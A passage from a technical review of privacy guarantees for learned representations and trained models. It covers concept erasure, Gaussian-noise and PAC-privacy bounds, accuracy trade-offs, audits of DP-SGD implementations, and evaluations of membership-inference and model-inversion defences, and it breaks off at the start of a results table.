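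Their own variant equalizes the averages within each diagnosis instead. This fits the aim of hiding only what the task doesn't already reveal, but the proof again covers only linear attackers, and the strongest attacker still scored 0.767.

### Erasure beyond linear attackers

Attempts to extend the guarantee have had mixed results. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) tested quadratic versions of LEACE, observed backfiring in all of them, and advises caution. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) trains a projection that makes the groups' distributions match. When the projection kept few dimensions, trained attackers did little better than chance, but this doesn't prove that other attackers would fail.

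*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) gives a theorem about nonlinear attackers. The method trains an encoder to produce vectors Z that are independent of S, and a decoder to rebuild the original data from Z and S together. If the decoder rebuilds the data perfectly and Z is truly independent of S, then Z reveals nothing about S and keeps as much other information as possible.

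The theorem is a useful guide to what training should aim for, but it doesn't certify any particular encoder, because it assumes the independence that a user would want the company to prove. Simai and colleagues say that training on a finite sample isn't guaranteed to achieve it. Their theory also assumes that the information worth keeping is independent of S, which isn't true of smiling if it is more common in one group. In simulations, small departures from this second assumption did little damage.

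### Adding noise

A guarantee based on added noise can be proved without any data. Suppose a phone runs any neural encoder, scales the output vector down to length 1 if it is longer, and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 2 to each coordinate. This is a form of local DP, but a direct calculation limits how well an attacker can infer a binary attribute more tightly than the bound based on ε.

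Take any two photographs. Their shortened vectors are at most 2 apart, because each is within a distance of 1 from zero. An attacker who has to decide which photograph produced a noisy vector learns nothing from the noise at right angles to the line between the two. The best strategy is to see which of the two points is nearer. This fails only when the noise along the line pushes the vector past the midpoint, so the balanced accuracy is at most

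Φ(2 / 2σ) = Φ(0.5) ≈ 69%

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. The advantage is at most 0.38.

The same limit applies to any binary attribute. As in the earlier argument for local DP, each group's distribution of Z is an average over photographs, so the two groups' distributions can't be further apart than those of the two most different photographs. The proof works for every population and covers the best possible attacker, including one who knows more about the user than the company does.

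The usual DP parameters would make this protection look much weaker. At δ = 0.00001, the same noise has an ε of about 4.4, and the general formula then gives an upper bound of 0.98 on the advantage.

But in 768 dimensions, a common size for embeddings, the noise is typically about 55 times (2 × √768) as long as the longest possible signal. The 69% limit also applies to the company's smile classifier. Lowering the limit to 55% would take a σ of about 8, making the noise about 220 times as long as the longest possible signal.

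The guarantee also weakens with repeated use. If the phone sends n vectors with fresh noise, the combined distance between two possible series of photographs can reach 2√n, so after ten vectors the limit on an attacker's balanced accuracy is 94%. The noise must be unpredictable, because an attacker who can work out the phone's random numbers can subtract the noise.

### Bounds on reconstruction

Some designers aim only to stop attackers from reconstructing the input, which can require less noise. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (2023) derives a limit on reconstruction accuracy from Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of different outputs change when the input changes slightly. If these probabilities barely change, any unbiased attacker (one whose reconstructions are correct on average) must make large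 errors. In tests on an image network split at three different depths, the measure also tracked how well a neural attacker reconstructed the inputs.

This limit applies only to unbiased attackers, which is a serious restriction because real attackers use what they know about typical faces, and that makes them biased. In the noise example, an unbiased estimate of the shortened vector has an expected squared error of at least 768 × 2² = 3,072, but an attacker who ignores Z and always guesses the zero vector has a squared error of at most 1.

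*PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) defines a guarantee that also covers biased attackers. The guarantee assumes that the input comes from a distribution the designer can sample, and it limits how much Z can improve an attacker's chance of success at a stated inference task. A cap on the mutual information between the input and Z limits this improvement for every attacker. To meet the cap, the designer runs the encoder on many inputs, measures how much the output vectors vary in each direction, and adds Gaussian noise to match. The designer doesn't have to analyze the encoder itself, so the method works for any neural network.

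To keep the leak within a cap of B nats, it is enough to add noise with variance √λⱼ · (Σᵢ √λᵢ) / 2B in each direction j, where λⱼ is the variance of the vectors in that direction. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that the amount of noise therefore depends on how many directions the vectors vary in, not on how many coordinates they have. Suppose 768-dimensional vectors have a total variance of 1 and the cap is 0.01 bits. The typical length of the noise is about 235 if the vectors vary equally in all directions, but only 27 if they vary equally in just ten. If a binary attribute splits the data into two equal groups, a leak of 0.01 bits limits an attacker's advantage in guessing it to 0.12.

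This saving depends on the sample being representative. If an unusual photograph moves the vector in a direction in which the sampled vectors hardly varied, there is little noise to hide it. The cap on mutual information allows this because it limits an average and such photographs are rare. When there are too many possible inputs to try, *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) estimates the variation from random samples, so any error in that estimate also affects the noise. *Residual-PAC Privacy* adds that an encoder can get the wrong amount of noise if its outputs change with arbitrary details, such as a random seed. For repeated releases, the designer also has to allow for what an attacker has learned from earlier ones.

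Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, prove a lower bound on the average error of any reconstruction attack, biased or unbiased. They study the records used in DP-SGD training, not a new user's vector. Their attacker knows the population, all the other training records and the network's weights at every step. They first bound the number of bits, γ, that training reveals about one record, using only the amount of noise and how often training samples each record. They then estimate the initial uncertainty about a record from a separate sample. They combine the two into a minimum error using rate–distortion theory, which relates the length of a description to its accuracy. On four image datasets, this minimum was still informative at values of ε above 10, where DP alone guarantees little.

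The training method enters the proof only through γ, so the same reasoning applies to a released vector if I(X;Z) replaces γ. For an input with m independent Gaussian coordinates, the attacker's error is at least 2^(−γ/m) times the error of guessing the average. If 10 bits leak about 1,000 coordinates, this factor is 0.993, so the attacker can hardly do better than guessing the average face, but 10 bits are more than enough to encode the user's ethnicity, sex and age group.

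Bourne and Allison let the analyst measure the error on a chosen feature, such as a sensitive attribute, instead of on the whole picture. But with the same 10 bits of leakage, the error on a single coordinate can be as low as 0.001 times that of a blind guess. A leakage limit must be well below one bit to protect both the picture and a binary attribute.

### What breaks each guarantee

A company's users change over time, and only the proof for Gaussian noise is unaffected by this.

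| Route | Attackers covered | Main assumption | What breaks it | If the population changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few possible outputs | All who have only Z | The sample represents the users | Several vectors from one person, or outside facts about them | The limit may fail if people within a group differ from before |
| Neural encoder with a trained attacker | Attackers no better than the trained one | The trained attacker is the best possible | A better attacker | No guarantee |
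| Known densities | All who have only Z | Accurate density estimates | Estimation error, or outside facts about the person | The designer has to estimate the densities again |
| Linear erasure | Linear attackers, for convex losses | The groups' averages match those in the fitting data | A nonlinear attacker | The averages can move apart |
| Gaussian noise | All | The phone adds unpredictable noise | Many releases from one person weaken it | The limit still holds |
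| PAC privacy | All, on average over inputs | The designer can sample the true distribution | A poor sample, or repeated releases without extra noise | The noise may be too weak |
| Fisher information | Unbiased reconstruction attacks | Outputs are random and their probabilities change smoothly with the input | Attackers who use knowledge of typical inputs | The designer has to check the new inputs |
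| Rate–distortion bound | All reconstruction attacks on a training record | Independent records and a valid entropy estimate | Related records; it also gives little protection to secrets of a few bits | The minimum error may be too high |

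## How much usefulness does each kind of protection cost?

The Gaussian noise that limits every attacker to a balanced accuracy of 69% on ethnicity also limits the company's smile detector to 69%. A sanitizer that hides only ethnicity can leave the smile detector's accuracy unchanged if every photograph clearly shows whether the person is smiling and smiling is equally common in both ethnic groups. If smiling is more common in one group, hiding ethnicity makes the detector less accurate.

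### The price of hiding one attribute

Suppose 20% of the people with S = 0 and 60% of the people with S = 1 are smiling. Let r₀ and r₁ be the shares of the two groups that the company's classifier calls smiling. If r₀ is 30%, the classifier must be wrong about at least 10% of the first group, because correct answers alone would have given 20%. In the same way, its error rate in the other group is at least |0.6 − r₁|. Adding the two gives

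Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |r₀ − 0.2| + |0.6 − r₁| ≥ 0.4 − |r₁ − r₀|

If Z reveals nothing about ethnicity, the classifier must label the same share of both groups as smiling, so the error rates sum to at least 0.4. If Z leaks a little, the gap between r₁ and r₀ can't exceed the best possible attacker's advantage, because anyone could use the smile classifier to guess ethnicity, so the error rates sum to at least 0.4 − Adv. This lower bound reaches zero at an advantage of 0.4, which an attacker could get anyway from correct answers about smiling.

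An encoder with access to both facts can reach this limit. It reports every label correctly when S = 0, but reports only one in three smiles when S = 1. It therefore labels 20% of each group as smiling, and all its errors fall on people with S = 1. If they are 10% of users, the overall error rate is only 4%, even though the detector is wrong about 40% of those people. A designer who looks only at overall accuracy has an incentive to put the errors in the smaller group.

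Zhao and colleagues prove a trade-off of the same kind using the Jensen–Shannon divergence D, which measures how far apart the label's distributions in the two groups are, from 0 to 1. Rearranged, their theorem says

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ D/3 − Adv

In the smile example D is 0.125, so with complete hiding the error rates must sum to at least 0.04. A second version of the theorem, ½(√D − √Adv)², applies when Adv is at most D and raises this minimum to 0.06. For a yes-or-no label, the direct bound is always at least as strong as both, because D can't exceed the difference between the two groups' rates. All three bounds are zero when the label is equally common in both groups.

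The direct bound lets a designer compare a sanitizer with local DP at the same level of protection. Suppose the designer wants to limit every attacker's advantage on ethnicity to 0.10, and the groups are the same size. An ideal sanitizer could still detect smiles with 85% accuracy. Local DP's general formula requires ε = 0.2 to guarantee the same limit, and then no vector can change the odds of a smile by more than a factor of 1.22. Since 60% of people aren't smiling, the odds against a smile start at 1.5 to 1, so "not smiling" is the best guess for every vector, and the company would get the same 60% accuracy by ignoring the vectors. Applying randomized response directly to the smile answer is slightly more accurate, at 62.5%, and keeps the advantage on ethnicity to 0.10 with ε = 0.51.

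However, the ideal sanitizer requires each person's ethnicity and expression, and its limit covers only ethnicity. Local DP loses additional usefulness because it also protects every other fact about the photograph.

### Adversarial training against two DP baselines

Zhao and colleagues compared nine methods on two datasets. On the Adult census records, the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the secrets were gender, age and education. On UTKFace, which contains more than 20,000 face photographs, the task was to recognize gender, and the secrets were age and ethnicity. The methods included gradient reversal, maximum-entropy training, Hamm's alternating method, ordinary training, DP-SGD, and local DP with Laplace noise. The researchers used the same network structure for every method on a given dataset and ran each test ten times.

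Local DP and the adversarial methods all made attackers err often, but both DP methods could reduce task accuracy much more than the adversarial methods did. Zhao and colleagues observe that DP noise either removed the task information along with the secret or was too weak to remove either. They conclude that adversarial training gives the best trade-off.

The comparison was fair only for choosing a method that stops attackers like the ones tested from learning one named attribute. DP-SGD protects the people in the training data, so its poor score for hiding a new user's age was to be expected. It loses accuracy by protecting those people, but the score doesn't measure that protection. Local DP protects every attribute against every attacker, but the test measured only one attribute at a time, and only against attackers that someone had trained. The adversarial methods also had the advantage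 of being trained on the quantity that the test measured.

A test of worst-case protection would reverse the ranking, because the adversarially trained encoders add no noise and their ε is therefore infinite. Zhao and colleagues say that DP "is not tailored to attribute obfuscation" and include it only as a baseline.

### Hiding everything except the task

Some designers hope to hide every attribute at once by training an encoder to keep only what the task needs. The idea comes from the principle of least privilege, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 computer security rule that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Stadler and colleagues define this principle for representations and prove that it usually conflicts with usefulness.

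They first consider a strict version, in which seeing Z must not raise the chance of guessing any attribute other than the task label by more than a factor of 2^γ. They prove in their first theorem that seeing Z then can't raise the chance of guessing the label by more than that factor either. This isn't very surprising, because one of the other attributes can be almost a copy of the label, such as "smiling" with one answer in a million changed.

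The second theorem removes this loophole by subtracting the fundamental leakage, which is what the correct label reveals by itself. The attacker now knows Y from the start, and the encoder satisfies least privilege at level γ if, for every attribute S,

Pr(correct guess of S with Z and Y) / Pr(correct guess of S with Y alone) ≤ 2^γ

Surprisingly, the limit on usefulness stays the same. If the task label has two equally common values and Z raises the accuracy of guessing it from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8, then γ must be at least log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits. Z therefore makes an attacker at least 1.8 times as likely to guess some attribute correctly, even if the attacker already knows the correct label.

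The theorem assumes a strictly positive posterior, meaning that every photograph has some chance, however small, of being labelled "smiling" and some chance of being labelled "not smiling". Stadler and colleagues consider this realistic for subjective labels, on which people disagree, and for labels that contain mistakes.

The proof uses maximal leakage, the largest factor by which Z makes any secret easier to guess. The label is one such secret, so Z makes it easier to guess by at most this factor. Maximal leakage depends only on which photographs are possible. If every photograph could have either label, learning the label rules out no photograph, so the maximal leakage is the same for an attacker who already knows the label. For that attacker, Z must therefore make some attribute easier to guess by at least as large a factor as it does the label for someone who doesn't know it.

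The theorem does not apply when the label is a function of the input, Y = g(X). The encoder can then compute the label and release only that, so Z reveals nothing beyond Y and γ is zero at full accuracy. Whether the theorem applies to the smile app depends on how the task is defined. If Y is a human's opinion of the photograph, it applies. If the user has agreed to reveal whatever answer a fixed program gives, the phone can run the program and send only the answer.

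### Can the leaking attribute be harmless?

The theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks, but not that anyone would mind the leak. Suppose an encoder sends only its yes-or-no answer about whether someone is smiling. Both answers are equally common, and each matches the human label 90% of the time. Let S be an attribute that is 0 if the answer and the label disagree, and otherwise a whole number from 1 to 9, chosen with equal probability. All ten values are equally likely, so an attacker who knows only the label guesses S correctly 10% of the time.

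An attacker who also has Z can see whether the encoder's answer matches the label. In the 10% of cases where it doesn't, the attacker knows S for certain. Otherwise the attacker has a one-in-nine chance of guessing S. The overall success rate is 20%, twice as high as before, even though Z adds only whether the answer matches the label, which few people would call sensitive.

The attribute in the general proof is just as artificial. It splits the possible inputs into pieces, almost all as rare as the rarest input. If the rarest photograph has a probability of one in a billion, the attacker's chance of guessing the right piece might rise from one in a billion to 1.8 in a billion. Stadler and colleagues suggest that limiting the attributes to a less rich class might permit a better trade-off, but this would also give up the guarantee that nothing else is revealed.

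Their experiments show that ordinary networks also leak attributes that are more meaningful. They used LFWA+, a set of about 13,000 face photographs, and each of 12 yes-or-no attributes served in turn as the task and as the secret. One attacker knew only the true task label. Another also had the encoder's vector, Z, and used a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) trained on a fifth of the photographs. For every task, Z raised this attacker's accuracy on at least one other attribute by a larger factor than it raised accuracy on the task. For example, vectors from a network trained to recognize oval faces revealed a lot about gender.

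Stadler and colleagues then used gradient reversal to censor whichever attribute had leaked most for each task. That attribute then leaked less, but another leaked more, and some attribute still had a larger gain than the task. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect. The theorem guarantees only that some attribute leaks, so the evidence that censoring one attribute increases the leakage of another comes from the experiments alone. After maximum-entropy training on the Adult records, two of the four attributes tested also had a larger gain than the task.

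These factors depend on how common each label is, so comparing them needs some care. If 80% of people have the same task label, even perfect accuracy improves on always guessing that label by a factor of only 1.25, while accuracy on an evenly split attribute can improve by a factor of 2. The attribute's factor can therefore be larger even if the attribute is no easier to recognize than the task label.

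Fundamental leakage can also be harmful. In LFWA+, the "attractive" label correlates with the gender label, so a user who asks only for an attractiveness score also reveals something about their gender, even when the encoder has γ = 0.

### Does least privilege cost as much as local DP?

Stadler and colleagues prove that an encoder with local DP at ε, measured in base 2, also satisfies least privilege at γ = ε. They infer that least privilege has the same trade-off with usefulness as local DP and therefore can't offer the same protection with less loss of usefulness. But the theorem only gives both the same upper limit, which an encoder may not be able to reach.

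A one-bit example shows the difference between least privilege and local DP. Let X be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the label Y match X 90% of the time, so the posterior is strictly positive. At a budget of 1 bit, least privilege allows the encoder to release X exactly, because doing so has a maximal leakage of 1 bit. The company then predicts Y with 90% accuracy. Local DP at the same budget requires that no output be more than twice as likely under one input as under the other. The best encoder then reports X truthfully two-thirds of the time, and the company predicts Y with only 63.3% accuracy.

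| Budget in bits | Ceiling from the theorem | Best accuracy, least privilege | Best accuracy, local DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53.6% | 52.9% | 51.4% |
| 0.5 | 70.7% | 66.6% | 56.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 90.0% | 63.3% |

So least privilege can reduce usefulness much less than local DP at the same number, because it is a weaker guarantee. In the last row, it allows the encoder to reveal the whole input, while under local DP an attacker is still wrong about X a third of the time. However, Stadler and colleagues' theorem does show that an encoder cannot be very useful for an uncertain label and also have a γ near zero.

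### Telling two encodings apart

The theorems by Carlini and colleagues about distinguishing two encodings also limit what a useful encoding can hide. But for a training set of 5,000 examples, the guaranteed leak raises the attacker's chance of guessing correctly only from 50% to about 50.007%. The stronger attack on single photographs requires an encoding that supports many unrelated tasks.

A further theorem covers encoders with only one task, such as smile detection. Suppose the encoder adds randomness, and a classifier that sees its output correctly labels 90% of smiling photographs and 90% of the others. If all smiling photographs had indistinguishable encodings, the classifier would be right 90% of the time on each one. The company could then encode a photograph many times and take the majority answer, which would almost always be correct. So if no efficient method can detect smiles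 with 95% accuracy, the encodings must be distinguishable. By the theorem, an attacker can then tell apart some pairs of photographs with the same label with an advantage of at least 0.35.

The theorem has nearly the same exception as least-privilege learning. An encoder that always outputs the correct label gives every photograph of a smiling person the same output, without reducing accuracy. But the phone must then solve the task perfectly by itself, and the company's server only receives the answer.

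Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing two known photographs is much easier than reconstructing an unknown one, and that their theorems don't rule out useful encodings that resist reconstruction. The theorems also don't show that an attacker would learn any particular sensitive attribute.

### What protection costs in video recognition

More recent figures are available for systems that recognize actions in video, such as a fall in a care home. *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* (Ul Amin, Ayaz and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of 32 papers, reports that adversarial methods keep accuracy near 80%, while DP often brings it below 70%. The papers behind these figures differ from the survey's account.

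For DP, the survey cites an accuracy of 76% at ε = 5 and about 45% at ε = 1. *Differentially Private Video Activity Recognition* (Luo, Zou and colleagues, 2023), the original work, reports 80.9% at ε = 5 on UCF-101, a dataset of 13,320 videos showing 101 actions. It reports 57.5% on the harder HMDB-51 dataset, which the survey names as the source of its figures. The survey's 76 is the improvement in percentage points over training a network from scratch with DP. The paper's tables of video results cover only ε = 5 and ε = 10, and its results at ε = 1 are for still images.

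These experiments also show how much the usefulness lost to DP depends on the training method. The figures below are for the same network on UCF-101 at ε = 5.

| Training method | Weights trained with DP | Clips per video | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 36.4 million | 1 | 4.9% |
| Adjust all weights of a pretrained network | 36.4 million | 1 | 29.2% |
| Train only the last layer | 77,700 | 1 | 75.1% |
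| Train only the last layer | 77,700 | 8 | 78.0% |
| Train the last and normalization layers | 110,000 | 8 | 80.9% |

DP-SGD adds noise to the gradient of every weight it trains, so training fewer weights means less noise in total. Using eight clips per video helps because the method averages their gradients before limiting the video's influence, so it can use more of each video without weakening the privacy guarantee. The network was pretrained on another set of videos, Kinetics-400, and the DP guarantee doesn't cover the people in those.

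With good pretraining, the loss of accuracy from differential privacy (DP) can be modest. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one pretrained network reached 90.3% accuracy without DP, 88.4% at ε = 8 and 84.7% at ε = 1. But the guarantee covers only training records, not a person the finished system films.

The survey's main figure for adversarial training is also hard to reconcile with its source. The survey says that training reduced attackers' cMAP from about 0.9 to 0.3 while action accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. cMAP, or class-based mean average precision, measures how well a classifier ranks images that show an attribute above those that don't, averaged over attributes. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Action Recognition* (2019) reports much smaller gains, with almost no loss of action accuracy. cMAP fell by about 7% when the action task used UCF-101 and by about 8% on a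 set of 515 HMDB-51 videos with privacy labels. Training was more effective at hiding which pair of actors appeared in a video, reducing attackers' accuracy by around 30%.

The attack test behind these results was fairly demanding, because the experimenters trained ten new networks on the sanitized video and reported the most successful one. They also showed sanitized videos to 40 volunteers, who could still recognize the actions but couldn't recognize the private attributes at all. Since the networks' cMAP had fallen by only about 8%, looking at sanitized video is a poor way to judge what a machine can extract from it. However, the networks' task was easier to defend against than it sounds, because for gender they predicted only whether a person's gender was identifiable, not what it was.

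*SPAct* (2022) trains a video sanitizer without labels for any private attribute, and reports better protection than label-based methods for attributes not used in training. This may reduce the problem of blocking one attribute while others still leak, although the least-privilege theorem still applies to this sanitizer if the action labels are uncertain.

The survey's ranking of adversarial training above DP therefore has the same weakness as Zhao and colleagues' comparison. Even if both methods reached 80% accuracy, they would protect different people against different attacks. Ul Amin and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that the papers they reviewed use incompatible measures of privacy and that fewer than 10% test against adaptive attackers.

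### A claim of protection without loss

*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (Samuelson, 2026), first released in March, claims that privacy no longer has to reduce accuracy. It describes an encoder that a company trains on the task's labels and runs inside its own trusted system, so that only short vectors leave. Training pulls the vectors of each class close together. Samuelson, an executive at Integrated Quantum Technologies, argues that nobody can recover the original inputs from these vectors.

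The main evidence comes from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A logistic regression trained on the raw pixels was right 92.4% of the time without differential privacy and 91.8% with it at ε = 8. Another logistic regression, trained on two-number vectors from the encoder, was right 98.6% of the time.

The encoder outperforms the baseline because logistic regression is a simple method, while the encoder is a deep network that has already learned to tell the digits apart. A fair baseline would be an equally powerful network without the privacy restriction. The DP baseline is also too simple. Luo, Zou and colleagues list five earlier DP methods that reached between 98.1% and 98.8% on MNIST at ε = 3 or lower, about the same as Samuelson's encoder.

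One of Samuelson's own experiments supports this explanation. The task was to predict a number from 90 features in a dataset of about 515,000 records, and the measure was R², the share of the variation that a model explains. With linear regression, the encoder raised R² from 0.232 to 0.329. With XGBoost, a much stronger method, R² was 0.333 on the raw data and between 0.334 and 0.339 on the encoded data, so nearly all of the gain disappeared.

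Encoding a digit makes the information about it easier for a simple classifier to use, but can't add to that information. Samuelson calls the encoded digits "strictly more informative" than the originals based on the accuracy of the classifier that uses them.

The more modest claim that an encoder can shrink the data a lot without losing accuracy on one task is plausible. The trade-off theorems allow this when the discarded information is irrelevant to the label. But it isn't evidence that a particular attribute is private. An attacker who can't reconstruct the data may still be able to infer the attribute, because two 32-bit numbers can easily encode a one-bit secret.

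The encoder's output is also less useful for other tasks, which these accuracy figures don't measure. A general face embedding can support many services, including ones nobody had thought of when the network was trained. An encoder that pulls all smiling faces towards one point keeps little information for any other purpose, so a company that later wants to detect tiredness would probably have to train a second encoder and collect a new vector from every phone.

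## How should a privacy claim be tested and stated?

A claim like Samuelson's needs support from a proof or attacks, and each can check the other. If an attack extracts more information than the proof allows, the proof or the software contains a mistake. Researchers call this check a privacy audit.

### Turning an attack into a value of ε

Most audits use membership inference against a model trained with DP. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the probability that the attacker says "yes" when the record was in the training data, and FPR, the false positive rate, the probability of a "yes" when it wasn't. DP limits every outcome, including the attacker's "yes", so

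TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ  and therefore  ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If an attacker identifies 10% of members at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, its detection rate is 100 times its false-alarm rate. When δ is negligible, ε must then be at least ln 100, or about 4.6. If ε were 1, no attacker could identify more than about 0.27% of members at that false-alarm rate.

This attacker's balanced accuracy is only 55%, which looks harmless. The earlier formula linking ε to the inference advantage would show only that ε is at least 0.2. Auditors therefore look for attacks whose positive guesses are almost always correct, even if such guesses are rare.

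### Finding bugs

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited Backpropagation Clipping, a training method whose designers reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits at ε = 0.21. The probabilities in differential privacy come from the randomness of training, so the auditors had to train many models. They mislabelled one image, drew a checkerboard in its corner to make it stand out, and trained 100,000 models with the image and 100,000 without it. Their attack classified the image as a member of the training set if a model's loss on it was below a threshold. The loss was below the threshold for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it.

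With 174 false alarms, ε = 0.21 allows only about 216 correct detections. To rule out luck, Tramèr and colleagues took the lower end of a confidence interval for the TPR and the upper end of one for the FPR, and concluded that ε was above 2.79. Without this precaution, one correct detection and no false alarms would seem to prove that ε is infinite.

The noise was 4,096 times too small because the code divided each person's maximum influence by the batch size, which an earlier step had already accounted for. The designers accepted the finding. Correcting the noise made the model much less accurate, so part of its apparent success had come from the bug.

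Tramèr and colleagues tried 25 images and kept the one that gave the strongest attack. They point out that a failed attack with this image would not have confirmed the claim, because DP covers every possible record.

Auditing noise that a phone adds to a vector takes much less computation, because the auditor can rerun the noise without retraining a network. For example, the earlier Gaussian-noise design shortens long vectors and limits every attacker to a balanced accuracy of 69%. An auditor can run it 10,000 times on each of two vectors that point in opposite directions, and guess from each output which one went in. A result of 75% would show that something is wrong. The auditor has to include long vectors, because if the developer forgot to shorten them, two vectors of length 1 would still give 69%, while two of length 10 would give almost 100%.

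Other audits have found related mistakes. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes code that limits the average gradient instead of each example's gradient, and code that adds too little noise for the batch size. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) tests a program that divides each gradient by the batch size before limiting it, which gives one example far more influence than the noise can hide. The paper's audit detected the violation at every claimed ε it tried, but an older audit missed it at the larger values.

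*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks a program's internal steps instead of attacking its output. The tool runs the program on one dataset and records the result of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset but substitutes the recorded results. In correct software, everything outside the noise steps should be identical in both runs, and the input to each noise step should change by no more than the programmer declared. For example, if a program counts people, doubles the count, and adds noise suited to the original count, the tool reports that the input changed by 2 where the code declared 1. Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations, even though they stopped checking each implementation at its first bug.

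Software can also follow its published description and still leak more than its proof allows, if the proof covers a slightly different computation. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* argues that this has happened with DP-SGD. The standard proof covers a noisy sum of gradients, but many programs then divide this sum by the actual or expected batch size. The divisor can differ between neighbouring datasets, so the amount of noise in the result gives a clue about which dataset the program used. A large network provides many such clues because every weight has its own noise. In audits of single training steps on small datasets, four implementations leaked more than the standard guarantee allows.

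### How close audits come to the proofs

Companies sometimes hope that a large proved ε overstates the true leak. Audits can test this, but an audit may need thousands of training runs, and few companies can train a large network that many times. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that needs only one. A coin toss decides whether each of many test records, called canaries, goes into the training data, and the auditor uses the trained model to guess which ones went in.

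Under pure DP, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), as in randomized response. Steinke and colleagues prove that the total number of correct guesses has the same limit it would have if each guess came from a separate run. At ε = 1, an auditor who makes 1,000 guesses should get at most 731 right on average. If more than 770 are right, the auditor can reject the claim with 95% confidence. Their audit of an image classifier with a proved ε of 4 showed that ε was at least 1.8.

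Later audits have narrowed this gap. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses each canary's exact score instead of reducing it to a yes-or-no guess. At a proved ε of 8, its lower bound was about 6.7, compared with 3.3 for Steinke and colleagues' method. The auditor sees the noisy gradient at every step, which most attackers would not, and the result assumes that the scores follow Gaussian distributions. Even so, it suggests that for a record chosen to be easy to detect, DP-SGD can leak nearly as much as the proof allows.

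Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, report that the audited ε is often within 30% of the proved ε, including in some audits where the attacker sees only the final model. They then add a filter that removes unusual-looking records during training. The filter doesn't change the proved ε, because its score for a record depends on other people's records only through a model trained with DP. But in their main tests the filter lowers the audited ε to about 0, with little loss of accuracy.

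Either the filtered training leaks much less than the proof allows, or current audits can't detect the leak. Modi and colleagues accept both possibilities. Auditors design canaries to stand out, so a filter for unusual records tends to remove the ones an audit relies on. Canaries designed to get past the filter also gave a lower audited ε with the filter than without it. Modi and colleagues still call the audited ε a "moving target" and say that it doesn't guarantee security against every attack.

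### Five defences without a useful proof

Many defences have only attack tests to support them. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, tested five methods that might protect training records on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Some change how the model learns, one scrambles its confidence scores, and one trains the final model only on synthetic images.

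Earlier tests averaged the attacker's success over everyone in the data, which hides how exposed some individuals are. Aerni and colleagues studied 20,000 undefended models and measured how often an attack detected each image's presence in the training data at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The average detection rate was 4%, but the rate for the most exposed image was 99.9%. They also describe an absurd defence that reveals whether one particular person is in the data and nothing about anyone else. It would pass a test based on averages, and its score would improve as the dataset grew.

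Mislabelled, ambiguous and atypical images were the most exposed, so Aerni and colleagues built 500 canaries that resemble them. This reduced the number of models needed per defence to 64. The defence that trains on synthetic images had looked like one of the most private on average, but the attack caught 72% of its canaries, the second-worst result of the five defences.

The right canary depends on the defence. SELENA, another of the five, trains its final model on predictions about each record from other models that weren't trained on that record. Its designers proved that this leaks nothing about a record if the attacker queries only that record. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover queries about a near-copy of the record, and a mislabelled image can influence those predictions too. When the mislabelled canaries had duplicates, the attack's success rate rose from 13.8% to 52.7%.

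Aerni and colleagues also adapted the attacks to two of the defences. HAMP scrambles confidence scores, and the standard attack caught only 2.1% of ordinary records. An attack that instead checked whether the model correctly labelled 18 shifted or mirrored copies of an image did almost three times as well. The other defence trains an encoder without labels. The adapted attack compares the encoder's vectors for two altered versions of an image, which tend to be more alike if the image was in the training set. This attack tripled the measured leakage, and anyone with a copy of the encoder could run it.

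None of the five defences beat well-tuned DP-SGD. DP-SGD reached 91% accuracy, and attacks on the defences with similar accuracy caught canaries at least 5.5 times as often. Another version of DP-SGD, tuned for at least 88% accuracy, protected privacy ten times better than HAMP, the most private of the five. Two defences reached 92–93% accuracy but leaked much more. DP-SGD also protected people poorly when Aerni and colleagues raised its accuracy to about 92%.

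This DP-SGD had no useful proof of privacy either. Its ε was above 3,000 in the more private version and above 100 million in the more accurate one, and even ε = 8 permits nearly perfect inference. Aerni and colleagues call its provable guarantees "vacuous", so the case for its privacy also depends on attack results. They know of no adaptive attack that beats the standard one against DP-SGD when the attacker sees only the final model, but somebody may find one.

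The reply is correct about the guarantee, but that doesn't justify the five defences, which leaked more in the same tests. The reply also shows how hard it is to get a meaningful ε at this accuracy. Modi and colleagues cite results for private training on CIFAR-10 of only 60% accuracy at an ε of about 1, and just over 80% at an ε of about 8.

### Small changes to an attack

In October, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) reported a similar problem with reconstruction. The attacker has a face classifier and an image generator, and adjusts the generator's input until the classifier recognizes the generated face as the target person. Researchers had often tested defences against one version of this attack with fixed settings. Smith and colleagues changed the loss that the attack minimizes and made its initial steps ten times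 larger.

The table shows how often a separate network recognized the reconstructed face as the right person. The classifiers were trained on FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photographs.

| Defence | Standard attack | Strongest attack | Increase |
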